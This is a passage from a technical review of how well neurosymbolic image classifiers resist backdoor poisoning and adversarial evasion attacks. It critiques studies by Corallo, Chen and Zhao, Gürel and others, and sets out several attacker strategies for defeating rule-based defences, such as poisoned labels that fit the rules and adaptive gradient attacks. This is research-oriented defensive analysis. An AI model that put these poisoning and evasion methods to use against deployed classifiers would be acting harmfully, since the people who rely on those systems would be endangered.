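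The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Richards and colleagues draw. On one task, a shortcut and a high ASR occurred together, and the shortcut may have contributed to the high ASR. Differences in how the two backbones learned, or the limit of 10 attack steps, could also explain some of the gap.

### Finding and preventing shortcuts

The plots that exposed the Pathfinder shortcut worked because people can see where the dots and lines are. Researchers have also developed more general methods, some of which apply before training. The countrss tool, described in an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues (2026) check whether a task allows any shortcuts and suggest extra constraints to remove them. They prove that the check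 is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

After training, developers can compare the concepts with labels, if they have any. Without labels, they can train several classifiers and see whether their concepts agree. Disagreement between accurate classifiers reveals a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule one out. On Pathfinder, separate training runs might well choose different dots. A method called bears trains an ensemble, often of 5 to 10 networks, to find different shortcuts, so that uncertainty in their average warns developers about concepts that the rules don't determine.

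Preventing shortcuts usually requires some concept labels. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) reduce the number needed by giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept and classifying new inputs by their similarity to these examples. The method assumes that inputs with the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. According to the overview, neither this method nor full concept labels removed every shortcut on the driving task.

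A network can satisfy some rules trivially. For example, it can satisfy "if A, then B" on every image by always predicting that A is false. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such predictions from concepts with the wrong meaning.

The overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues compares ten prevention strategies by the resources they require and whether they remove shortcuts, but not by their effect on attacks. Some strategies could change the attack success rate for reasons unrelated to removing shortcuts. For example, smoothing makes concept predictions less confident, so a rule would more easily overturn a correct one.

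Researchers could use digit addition to test directly whether shortcuts make attacks easier. One group of classifiers would train on the 16 even-even and odd-odd pairs, which allow shortcuts. The other would train on 16 pairs that include each of the ten digits paired with itself. Those ten pairs rule out every shortcut because each sum identifies its digit. For example, only 7 gives 14 when added to itself. Both groups would have the same backbone, program and number of training images, and the researchers would run the same attack on pairs that both groups add correctly.

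## When do rules stop a backdoor?

Rules stop a backdoor when they make the attacker's chosen answer impossible, or possible for only a small share of inputs. The network can still learn the trigger, so an attacker who picks an answer the rules allow, or who accepts any wrong answer, often succeeds. The main evidence comes from Corallo and colleagues, who trained DeepProbLog classifiers and ordinary networks on the same poisoned data. Four bachelor theses from Delft University of Technology report smaller tests of rules applied during training.

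### One altered image and a trusted context

Three of the four tasks have two inputs, an image and a context, which is a piece of known information. The attacker can alter the image but not the context.

- In addition, the image shows a handwritten digit, the context is a number from 0 to 9, and the answer is their sum.
- In multiplication, the answer is their product.
- In the clothing task, the image shows one of ten kinds of clothing or accessory, and the context names a second item. The classifier has to name the item in the image. The rules allow only an answer that suits the same season as the second item and belongs on a different part of the body.

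The fourth task, driving, has no context. The network predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts from a traffic scene, and the rules derive from them whether the car should go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

The ordinary network passes the encoded image and the context to its learned final layers. In DeepProbLog, only the program receives the context, so the network must classify the digit or item without it.

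The attacker adds a trigger to 10% of the training images and replaces their labels. Corallo and colleagues tried four kinds of trigger: a visible patch (BadNet), a slight warping of the whole image (WaNet), a change to the image's frequencies (FTrojan) and a faint reflection (ReFool). FTrojan failed against both classifiers on addition and multiplication, so the comparisons on those tasks use only the other three.

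### Impossible answers

The contrast is sharpest for multiplication. With the BadNet trigger and the target 0, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9% against both the neural classifier and DeepProbLog. With the target 13, it averaged 59.9% against the neural classifier and 0% against DeepProbLog. No two digits have the product 13, so DeepProbLog's program can't give that answer, whatever digits its network predicts. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to 13 being prime, but 7 is also prime, and it is the product of the digits 1 and 7.

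The DeepProbLog classifier learns nothing about the trigger from the label 13. The probability of 13 is zero for every digit, so its derivative with respect to each digit's probability is also zero.

The network's ASR averaged 59.9% with a standard deviation of 48.9 percentage points, which is what three runs near 100% and two near zero would give. The paper's text puts the network's ASR for this target at 84% or more with every trigger, but that matches the results for addition. WaNet and ReFool were more reliable for this target, each with an ASR of 89% against the network and still 0% against DeepProbLog.

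In the driving task, Corallo and colleagues tested two combinations of actions that never occur in the clean data. The rules forbid the first, "forward and stop", but allow the second, no action at all. Backdoors targeting "forward and stop" never succeeded against DeepProbLog, while their ASR against the network ranged from 42% to 99.7% depending on the trigger. Backdoors targeting no action succeeded about equally often against both, with an ASR of 47% to 99% for DeepProbLog and 53% to 99.6% for the network. The rules therefore blocked a contradictory answer but not an unusual one that they allowed. A simple check on an ordinary network's output would give the same protection against forbidden answers.

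### Predicting the success rate from the rules

Most targets are neither always possible nor always impossible. For these, Corallo and colleagues calculate a limit on the ASR from the rules and the contexts. Suppose the trigger always makes the network predict the same concept $z$. The attacker then gets the target $y_t$ only on inputs whose context $c$ combines with $z$ to give $y_t$. Reachability is the share of such inputs for the attacker's best choice of $z$:

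$$\mathcal{R}(y_t)=\max_{z}\ \Pr_{c}\big[\mathcal{K}(z,c)=y_t\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{K}(z,c)$ is the answer that the program derives from the concept and the context. If the ten contexts in the multiplication task are equally common, the calculation is short:

- For target 0, a trigger that the network reads as 0 gives the product 0 in every context, so reachability is 1.
- For target 13, no digit works in any context, so reachability is 0.
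- For target 24, the attacker can choose 3, 4, 6 or 8. Each works in only one context (3 needs 8, 4 needs 6, and so on), so reachability is 0.1.

In the driving task, where every concept comes from the attacked image, reachability is 1 if any combination of concepts gives the target and 0 otherwise.

The table compares reachability, calculated from the contexts in the test data, with the results for the BadNet trigger.

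| Task | Target | Reachability | ASR, DeepProbLog | ASR, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Addition | 9 | 10.5% | 9.8% | 99.8% |
| Addition | 13 | 10.5% | 10.1% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 0% | 59.9% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2% | 10.0% | 80.7% |
| Clothing | Bag | 81.2% | 81.6% | 99.9% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 60.5% | 58.8% | 99.4% |
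| Driving | Forward | 100% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Driving | No action | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

For every target tested, including those not listed here, BadNet's ASR against DeepProbLog was within three percentage points of reachability. It exceeded reachability for three clothing targets, by at most half a point. Weaker triggers fell well short of reachability on some tasks. For example, WaNet's ASR was only 47% to 59% on the permitted driving actions.

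Corallo and colleagues instead compare reachability with the average ASR over all four triggers, but a limit is better judged against the strongest attack. Their averages for driving also don't match their detailed results. They report averages of 61% to 68% for the permitted actions, but the detailed results for the four triggers average 83% to 85%.

They also suggest that an attacker who doesn't know how common each context is could assume that all are equally common. This gives a rough estimate but not an upper limit. For the T-shirt target, the estimate is 40%, because four of the ten items are compatible with a T-shirt. The attack reached 58.8% because those four are unusually common as contexts.

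The published rates for targeted ASR seem to include inputs whose correct answer was already the target, although the formula excludes them. With those inputs excluded, an attack that does nothing should score close to zero. Yet the failed FTrojan attack scored 19.0% for the product 0, which 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits give, and about 10% for the sum 9, which 10 of the 100 pairs give. A breakdown of the results for the product 0 also includes 1,033 inputs with the context 0, where every product is 0 before the attack.

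This matters little for large contrasts, such as 99.9% against 10.0%, but it weakens some of the apparent agreement between prediction and result. For the sum 9, reachability is 10.5% and the observed rate is 9.8%, but a trigger with no effect would produce roughly the same rate.

### The network still learns the trigger

Corallo and colleagues found evidence that training with rules does not keep the trigger out of the network, even when targeted ASR is low. They plotted the encoder's internal representations and saw that images with the trigger formed a separate cluster in DeepProbLog, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The cluster appeared at a lower poisoning rate than in the ordinary network. They did not plot a classifier trained on clean data, so some of the clustering could arise because images with the same patch look alike.

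The results for individual contexts are stronger evidence. For addition with the target 0, the attack worked on 96.6% of inputs with the context 0 and on none of the others. The network had learned to classify the trigger as a 0, and adding 0 to any larger number doesn't give 0. In the clothing task, the attack with the T-shirt target worked on nearly 100% of inputs with a compatible item and on none of the others.

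Multiplication with the target 24 shows what happens when the labels demand different digits in different contexts.

| Context | Digit needed for 24 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 13.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 33.1% |
| 6 | 4 | 36.7% |
| 8 | 3 | 14.4% |
| Any other | None | 0% |

If images and contexts are paired at random, these rates are also the shares of triggered images that the network classifies as 8, 6, 4 and 3. They add up to 97.9%, so after training, the network outputs one of the four useful digits for almost every triggered image. But it has no access to the context, so it can't match the digit to the context, and the overall ASR stays near 10%.

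A classifier can have a low targeted ASR and still be unsafe, as the same numbers show. Only about 40% of the images really show a 3, 4, 6 or 8, so the network must misread at least 58% of the triggered images. A misread digit gives a wrong product unless the context is 0, so more than half of the answers are wrong, although the attacker gets the answer 24 only a tenth of the time.

### When any wrong answer will do

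Corallo and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks, in which the attacker raises each poisoned label to the next one.

| Task | Trigger | ASR, network | ASR, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | BadNet | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| Addition | WaNet | 55.6% | 86.4% |
| Addition | ReFool | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Multiplication | BadNet | 79.8% | 51.6% |
| Multiplication | WaNet | 83.3% | 0.6% |
| Multiplication | ReFool | 91.2% | 12.7% |
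| Clothing | BadNet | 99.7% | 78.3% |
| Clothing | WaNet | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| Clothing | ReFool | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Driving | BadNet | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Driving | WaNet | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Driving | ReFool | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The rules did not consistently protect against backdoors in addition and driving. Raising a sum by one fits the rules of addition because the network only has to classify each digit, except 9, as the next one up, whatever the context. The classifier's predictions shifted in this way.

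Multiplication looks like an exception, which Corallo and colleagues attribute to its large number of possible answers. A more specific reason may be that adding one to a product usually gives a label that no digit can produce if the other digit stays the same. For example, 3 × 4 becomes 13, which is not a multiple of 3 or 4. Apart from the highest label, which wraps around to 0, the new label is possible only when the other digit is 1. Most of the poisoned labels therefore gave the network no useful training signal.

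An attacker could avoid this problem by labelling every triggered image 0. The product would then be wrong for 81 of the 100 pairs of digits, and the targeted tests show that the network learns this trigger easily. DeepProbLog's low rates on multiplication are therefore due in large part to the attacker's poor choice of labels. The paper's conclusion that neurosymbolic classifiers are more robust on average also depends on which targets the researchers chose, whereas a real attacker would choose the easiest one.

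### Why the limit may not hold for evasion

Reachability assumes that the trigger always produces the same concept. The results for 24 don't meet this condition, since the network read the trigger as four different digits, but the limit still held. The reason is that the reading didn't depend on the context. If the network reads the trigger as digit $z$ with probability $r_z$ in every context, the success rate is

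$$\sum_z r_z\,\Pr_c\big[\mathcal{K}(z,c)=y_t\big]$$

This is a weighted average of the rates for single digits, so it can't exceed the highest of them, which is the reachability.

An evasion attack can break this independence. The attacker may know the context of each image, so they can aim for whichever digit gives the target on that input. The rules then impose a weaker limit, the share of contexts in which at least one digit works:

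$$\Pr_{c}\big[\text{some } z \text{ gives } \mathcal{K}(z,c)=y_t\big]$$

The table compares the two limits when all ten contexts are equally common. The figures are calculations from the rules, not results of attacks.

| Task | Target | Same digit for all inputs | Digit chosen for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Addition | 9 | 10% | 100% |
| Addition | 13 | 10% | 60% |
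| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10% | 40% |

The limit changes most for the sum 9. A backdoor that always uses the same digit produces this sum in one context out of ten, but one whose digit varies with the context can produce it in all ten, using 9 when the context is 0, 8 when it is 1, and so on. The rules still protect only targets that are impossible in most contexts. In the clothing task, the two limits are equal because the answer is "T-shirt" only if the network classifies the image as a T-shirt.

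Evasion wouldn't necessarily succeed this often under the weaker limit, since the attacker still has to change the network's prediction within the perturbation budget. But Corallo and colleagues didn't run an evasion attack with the same target, and the low backdoor rates on addition aren't evidence that DeepProbLog would resist one.

Their backdoor attacker also chooses each new label based only on the old one, which favours the rules. An attacker who could see the context during poisoning could label each triggered image with the context plus 1. These labels would all fit the rules and train the network to classify the trigger as a 1. Corallo and colleagues also note that each of their tasks contains only one image, whereas in tasks with more images an attacker might be able to put triggers on several.

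### Student tests of rules in the training loss

The four Delft theses address part of this question. Two test semantic loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking rules, and two test Logic Tensor Networks. All four are student projects, and they aren't fully independent of the paper by Corallo and colleagues, because one of their supervisors, Andrea Agiollo, co-wrote it.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Becerra Merodio, 2025) used photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no labels. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images to make the network predict "moustache" whenever a patch appeared. The rules came from correlations in the data, such as "a person with a moustache is male". Balanced accuracy, in the last column, averages the accuracy on labels that are present and the accuracy on labels that are absent.

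| Rules | Weight of the penalty | ASR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | About 77% |
| 50 rules, some about moustaches | 0.2 | 68.1% | About 77% |
| 48 rules, none about moustaches | 0.2 | 99.5% | About 77% |
| 4 rules, all about moustaches | 0.2 | 99.9% | About 77% |
| 50 rules, some about moustaches | 2 | 9.4% | 63.2% |
| 4 rules, all about moustaches | 2 | 41.9% | 73.1% |

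Rules that mentioned the target label lowered the attack success rate, and rules that didn't mention it had no effect. But the four moustache rules alone made no difference until Becerra Merodio raised their weight. The software didn't adjust the penalty to account for the number of rules, so a shorter list had less influence on training.

The reduction to 68.1% is also uncertain, because Becerra Merodio trained each classifier with only one random seed, and nine versions of the patch gave rates from 68.1% to 78.2% with the same 50 rules. At the higher weight, the network may have become less likely to predict a moustache on any face, with or without a patch. Its accuracy on real moustaches would show whether this happened, but the thesis reports only the average accuracy over all labels.

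The rules could help here because the poisoned labels broke them. More than 80% of the faces have the label "no beard", which conflicts with "moustache", and the attacker changed only the moustache label. An attacker who also changed the conflicting labels would remove the contradiction, so the penalty would probably offer little protection.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) tested semantic loss against the WaNet backdoor attack on photographs of 20 animals with 45 attributes. The attacker's target was an imaginary animal with both flippers and hooves. The attack success rate stayed high with rules taken directly from correlations and with a set of about 500 "if A, then B" rules. Only a set of about 300 rules, which Hamar had filtered and checked by hand, clearly reduced it.

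The automatic method accepted a rule if it held for at least 95% of the animals. With only 20 animals, this threshold admits false rules about rare attributes. If only one animal has attribute A, the rule "if A, then B" can fail for at most that one animal, so it passes for any B, and two contradictory rules can both pass. Hamar's ASR is a weighted accuracy over all the attributes, so an attack that gets only some of them right can score highly. This ASR isn't comparable with the rates reported by Corallo and colleagues or Becerra Merodio.

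In *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, Guranda (2025) used Logic Tensor Networks to test the kind of labelling that Corallo and colleagues left out. The classifier adds two digit images. The attacker puts a patch on the first and labels the pair with 1 plus the second digit, so the label always fits the rules. The network read the marked digit as a 1 in 12% to 100% of cases, depending on the size and position of the patch. The larger patches reached at least 93%, while accuracy on clean sums stayed between 95% and 98%. This supports the view that rules offer little protection when the poisoned labels fit them.

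When both images carried the patch, the attack success rate was always 0%, but Guranda counted only digits that the classifier read as 1. In one of these tests, the classifier still gave the sum the attacker wanted, 2, for 45% of the pairs. It may have read each patched image as either a 0 or a 2. If it did so independently and equally often, the sum would be 2 half the time.

Some of Guranda's tests with two-digit numbers had the opposite problem, with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0.3%. A classifier that reads every image as a 1 would produce almost the same figures, because it would always answer 11 + 11 = 22, which is correct for 0.23% of random pairs. Such a failure would be obvious before anyone used the classifier, so it isn't a successful backdoor. All of Guranda's results come from one random seed. The comparison network, which had an ASR of 99.93%, recognised only single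 digits.

Chiru (2025), in *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, tested a weaker attacker, who alters training images but leaves their labels correct (a clean-label attack). The attack success rate (ASR) reached about 15% when the task was to find the remainder after dividing one digit by another, and about 1% for addition. When the attacker also changed the labels, the ASR rose to about 75% for remainders but stayed low for addition. The low rates for addition can't be credited to the rules, because the attacks also failed against an ordinary network on that task.

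## Can redundant attributes correct the ones under attack?

Redundant attributes can correct attacked ones if the classes differ in enough attributes and the attack changes only a few of them. An attribute is a concept that helps describe a class, such as the colour or shape of a traffic sign. Chen and Zhao built a classifier on this principle. Under attack, it was much more accurate than a standard classifier on digits, but not on faces or traffic signs. In most of the tasks Richards and colleagues used, the class descriptions were too similar to guarantee any correction.

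### The link to error-correcting codes

Engineers who send data over a noisy line use codewords that differ from each other in at least $d$ positions. If noise changes fewer than half of $d$ positions, the received word is still closer to the original than to any other codeword, so the receiver can recover the original by choosing the nearest one. The number of errors that the receiver can always correct is

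$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Class descriptions can work in the same way. The minimum class distance $d$ is then the smallest number of attributes in which the descriptions of two classes differ. Take three traffic signs:

| Sign | Colour | Shape | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Red | Octagon | Word |
| Turn right | Blue | Circle | Arrow |
| Priority road | White | Diamond | None |

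Any two of these signs differ in all three attributes, so $d=3$ and $r=1$. Suppose an attacker makes the network read a stop sign as blue. The description "blue, octagon, word" differs from the stop sign in one attribute, from "turn right" in two and from "priority road" in three, so the stop sign is still the nearest class. If the attacker also changes the shape to a circle, the nearest class is "turn right".

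A no-entry sign (red, circle, bar) would lower $d$ to 2. The reading "red, circle, word" is one attribute away from both the stop sign and the no-entry sign, so a classifier could detect the error but not identify the sign. Speed limits of 30 and 50 differ only in the number, which gives $d=1$. One misread attribute then produces another valid sign, so the classifier cannot detect the error.

### Descriptions without redundancy

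For CIFAR-10, Richards and colleagues list which of eleven yes-or-no concepts apply to each class. Six pairs of classes differ in only one concept:

| Pair | Only difference |
|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Retractable claws |
| Dog and horse | Hooves |
| Horse and deer | Antlers |
| Ship and automobile | Wheels |
| Automobile and aeroplane | Wings |
| Automobile and truck | Trailer |

So $d=1$, and the rules can't guarantee that even a single error will be corrected. Eight of the ten classes appear in these pairs. Frogs differ from dogs in two concepts, and only birds differ from every other class in at least three. If redundancy helps, attacks should succeed less often on birds, but Richards and colleagues don't report attack success rates for each class.

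The distance is small because the researchers kept the number of concepts to a minimum, and correction needs extra ones. Eleven concepts would be enough in principle, since coding theory shows that eleven yes-or-no values can describe up to 24 classes with any two differing in at least five values. But visible properties that fit such a pattern are hard to find because real properties tend to be nested. For example, the only class with antlers also has hooves.

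This lack of redundancy may be one reason the rules made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, but nobody has tested this. Nearly every attack succeeded at the chosen budget, and attacks that strong may change too many concepts at once for a larger $d$ to help. Counting the wrong concepts in each attacked photo would show whether correction was possible.

The leaf and speech tasks have the same limitation. The eleven leaf species have only four textures among them, so at least two species have the same texture and differ in at most two attributes. "Nine" and "five" differ in two phonemes. In digit addition, changing any one digit changes the sum, so $d=1$ there too. This kind of correction therefore can't explain the neurosymbolic advantage on digits.

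### How the robust circuit works

The robust neural probabilistic circuit of Chen and Zhao differs from their standard version only in how it combines the outputs of the network and the circuit:

1. Find the combinations of attributes that are common in the training data, and assign each to its most probable class. Call the set for class $y$ $V_y$.
2. Compute $d$ between these sets, and from it $r$.
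3. Give each class a neighbourhood $N(y,r)$, made up of $V_y$ and every uncommon combination that differs from a member of $V_y$ in at most $r$ attributes. These neighbourhoods can't overlap, because $2r$ is less than $d$.
4. For a new image, add up the probability that the network assigns to each neighbourhood.
5. Multiply each total by the class probabilities that the circuit gives for the common combinations in that neighbourhood, then add the results.

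With $A$ for the attributes, the score of class $y$ is

$$\Phi(y\mid x)=\sum_{\tilde y}P\big(A\in N(\tilde y,r)\mid x\big)\sum_{a\in V_{\tilde y}}P(y\mid a)$$

Dividing by the total of all the scores turns them into probabilities. Chen and Zhao call this class-wise integration.

The three traffic signs show why redundancy helps. Suppose the network gives the correct value of each stop sign attribute a probability of 0.9, and each of the two wrong values 0.05. An attack then raises "blue" to 0.999 and lowers "red" and "white" to 0.0005 each.

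| Class | Exact description, clean | Exact description, attacked | Neighbourhood, clean | Neighbourhood, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.729 | 0.0004 | 0.972 | 0.810 |
| Turn right | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.007 | 0.097 |
| Priority road | 0.0001 | Less than 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

A program that scores only the exact descriptions now classifies the image as "turn right", because one very confident error outweighs two correct attributes. The neighbourhood of the stop sign still has a probability of 0.81, since the shape and the symbol are enough to place the image there. Even if the probability of "blue" reached 1, that of the "turn right" neighbourhood could not exceed 0.0975.

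Redundancy also gives the simpler program some protection. The attacker has to make "blue" more than 324 times as probable as "red" to change the program's answer. If the two signs differed only in colour, making "blue" slightly more probable would be enough.

The robust circuit is also faster. For five digits, the standard version evaluates the circuit for all 100,000 combinations, while the robust version does so only for the ten common ones. This cut the time for a test run from 16.5 to 8.6 seconds.

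### What Theorem 4.7 proves

Chen and Zhao support the method with a theorem that compares how much an attack could change the answers of the two circuits. The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent and that the network uses randomness to satisfy $\epsilon$-differential privacy, meaning here that no change within the budget can multiply the expected probability of an attribute value by more than $e^{\epsilon}$. For a combination of $K$ attributes, the factor is at most $e^{K\epsilon}$.

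Write $\Lambda$ for an upper limit on the change in each circuit's answer, $|\mathcal{A}_k|$ for the number of values of attribute $k$, and $\alpha=e^{K\epsilon}-1$. The theorem states

$$\Lambda_{\text{standard}}\le\frac{|\mathcal{A}_1|\cdots|\mathcal{A}_K|}{2}\,\alpha,\qquad \Lambda_{\text{robust}}\le\alpha$$

For five digits, the bounds are $50{,}000\,\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Chen and Zhao emphasise that this gap grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

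But ordering two upper bounds doesn't order the true values. A person known to be under three metres tall may be shorter than a person known to be under two. The bound for the standard circuit is also much looser than it needs to be. The proof lets every combination change by $\alpha$ and adds up all the combinations. Under the same assumptions, however, a combination with probability $P(a\mid x)$ can change by at most $\alpha P(a\mid x)$, and these probabilities sum to 1. With $\tilde x$ for the attacked image,

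$$\Lambda_{\text{standard}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\frac12\sum_a\big|P(a\mid \tilde x)-P(a\mid x)\big|\Big]\le\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

This is half the bound for the robust circuit, so the exponential gap disappears. Chen and Zhao describe a case in which both their bounds are exact, but it requires changing probabilities that are zero, which the privacy assumption rules out.

Their appendix compares the two limits. If every neighbourhood has a probability of at least $c$ on every image, then $\Lambda_{\text{robust}}\le\Lambda_{\text{standard}}/c$. With ten classes, $c$ can't exceed 0.1, because the neighbourhoods don't overlap. The inequality therefore allows the robust circuit's limit to be ten times as large as the standard circuit's. Neither result proves that class-wise integration is more robust, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

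### Results on digits, faces and signs

Chen and Zhao restricted the attribute combinations in each dataset to make $d$ large enough. They compared the two circuits with a concept bottleneck model and a deep concept reasoner, which learns logical rules over its concepts.

| Dataset | Attributes | Classes | $d$ | $r$ | Clean accuracy: bottleneck | Clean accuracy: standard circuit | Clean accuracy: robust circuit |
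|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Sum of five digits | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic faces | 8 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 99.8% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

The deep concept reasoner scored between 98.5% and 99.5%. The correction therefore cost almost no clean accuracy.

The restrictions make these tasks unusually favourable. Each digit task has only ten combinations, and no two have the same digit in the same position, so one correctly read digit identifies the whole combination and its sum. The original traffic-sign dataset has $d=1$, so Chen and Zhao merged 29 types of sign into four groups. For example, the classifier no longer has to tell a speed limit of 30 from one of 50.

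The main attack was again PGD aimed at one attribute at a time, and Chen and Zhao averaged the results over the attributes. The $L_\infty$ budgets for signs were the same as for digits, and those for faces ran from 0.01 to 0.05. For five digits at the largest budget, 0.11, the robust circuit's accuracy stayed above 80%, while the standard circuit's fell below 40%. Measured as relative loss, the attack's success rate was about 60% or more against the standard circuit and less than 20% against the robust one. An attack with a budget on the overall size of the change (an $L_2$ budget) gave a similar result, with accuracy below 60% for the standard circuit and above 80% for the robust one. On faces, the two circuits performed almost identically, and both held up well even at the larger budgets.

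The researchers then attacked several digits at once, with a budget of 0.11. On three digits, where $r=1$, the robust circuit led the best alternative by up to 45 percentage points when one digit was under attack. On five digits, where $r=2$, it led by up to 37 points with two digits under attack. Its lead tended to shrink when more than $r$ digits were under attack, as coding theory suggests.

Varying the size of the neighbourhoods further supports this. For five digits, accuracy under attack was highest at $r=2$, the value that follows from $d$. With $r=5$, every neighbourhood contains all ten combinations, so the image does not affect the answer, and accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack. A program that always answers 26 would score the same, because three of the ten combinations add up to 26.

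However, Chen and Zhao report that the robust circuit remained well ahead of the other models at other values of $r$. At $r=0$, the neighbourhoods contain only the common combinations and correct nothing. Part of the advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring combinations that never occur in the training data.

None of these attacks targets the final class. The attacker makes attributes wrong without checking whether the errors point to the same wrong class, and scattered errors are easier to correct. An adaptive attacker would choose a wrong class whose description is close to the correct one, then change just enough attributes to make the classifier predict it. The score $\Phi$ is differentiable, so PGD could also attack it directly. Accuracy would probably be lower under either attack than the reported figures.

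### One change, several wrong attributes

A code guarantees correction only up to a certain number of errors, which an attacker can try to exceed. On traffic signs, attacking any one attribute also sharply reduced the accuracy of the others. Chen and Zhao call this attack propagation and attribute it to correlations in the training data, where diamond-shaped signs are always white. A network that learns to recognise white partly from the diamond shape will misread the colour when an attack disturbs the shape. With $r=1$, two wrong attributes already exceed the guarantee. The robust circuit did no better than the standard one here, and the advantage of both over the other models shrank as the budget grew.

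This happened even though each attribute had its own small network. A shared backbone, like those in Richards and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and leaf classifiers, should make it worse because every attribute then depends on the same internal features.

To estimate how much protection redundancy might give, suppose each attribute's score is a weighted sum of the same pixels, with independent, normally distributed random weights. A perturbation that pushes $K$ scores at once moves each of them, on average, $1/\sqrt{K}$ times as far as a perturbation of the same size that targets only one. An attacker has to change three attributes to defeat a code that corrects two errors, which takes about 1.7 ($\sqrt3$) times the budget needed to change one. The increase is smaller if the scores depend on similar features. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, there is no increase if each attribute depends on separate pixels,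 as in the digit tasks, because that budget limits each pixel separately.

Chen and Zhao suggest increasing $d$ by repeating attributes or adding new ones. Repeating an attribute raises $d$, but if both copies come from the same network, an attack that changes one also changes the other. A new attribute helps only if the attacker can't change it along with the others.

Chen and Zhao also tried to reduce attack propagation by training the network on images in which a randomly chosen attribute was under attack. Attacking one attribute then did much less damage to the others, and both circuits became more robust than the two comparison models. But they don't report giving the comparison models the same training, so the training may account for some of this lead.

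### Separate models for shape and content

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system, KEMLP, which checks an ordinary traffic sign classifier using separate models that detect properties such as shape, colour and content. Two kinds of rule connect the classifier to these detectors. A preventive rule states what a sign must have, such as "a stop sign is an octagon". A permissive rule states what is sufficient to identify a sign. Each rule has a learned weight, and KEMLP chooses the answer with the highest total weight, counting both the rules the answer satisfies and its agreement with the main classifier. If the classifier labels a sign "stop" but the shape detector finds no octagon, that answer does not receive the weight of the octagon rule.

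Gürel and colleagues prove that enough detectors can outvote a main network that is always wrong under attack. In the simplest case there are $n$ permissive and $n$ preventive detectors. Each responds correctly with probability $p$ when its rule should support the answer, and gives a false response with probability $q$ otherwise. Averaged over clean and attacked images, the accuracy is then at least

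$$1-e^{-2n(p-q)^2}$$

With $p=0.8$, $q=0.2$ and $n=5$, this is 97%. But the proof assumes that the detectors err independently. An attack that fools several detectors together breaks this assumption, as attack propagation does for the robust circuit.

The experiments used 12 types of German road sign. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network, alone and within KEMLP, for $L_\infty$ budgets measured in grey levels out of 255.

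| Budget | Network alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

At a budget of 8, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 27%. The gain was larger against physical attacks on stop signs, where accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%. A network already trained to withstand occlusion reached 90% on its own and 100% with KEMLP. All the results for physical attacks are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of about 40 images.

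These white-box attacks were not adaptive, because Gürel and colleagues designed them to fool only the main network, although the detectors also received the altered images. They also trained copies of the whole system and attacked those, which is closer to an adaptive attack but works only if images altered to fool a copy also fool the original. A stronger test would attack the main network and the detectors together, using the sum of their losses.

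As Chen and Zhao point out, KEMLP uses attributes only to correct a network that already predicts the class, so a few attributes can be enough. The robust circuit instead predicts the class from the attributes alone, so they must distinguish every class.

### Recognising objects by their parts

Parts such as a head, a wing or a wheel can also serve as redundant evidence, since an attacker may have to disguise several of them. *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which one network divides the image into parts and a tiny classifier names the object. On three datasets, the model was more accurate and more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. At the same level of robustness, its clean accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher. Sitawarin and colleagues trained both stages together, so the model is differentiable and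 an attacker can pass gradients through all of it.

However, a learned network makes the final decision, so this result does not show that fixed rules help. The part-based model also learned from part labels, which contain more information than object labels alone. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows in theory and experiments that finer labels can make a classifier more robust, which suggests that this extra information could matter by itself. The benefit may therefore come from what the network learns during training rather than from correcting errors afterwards.

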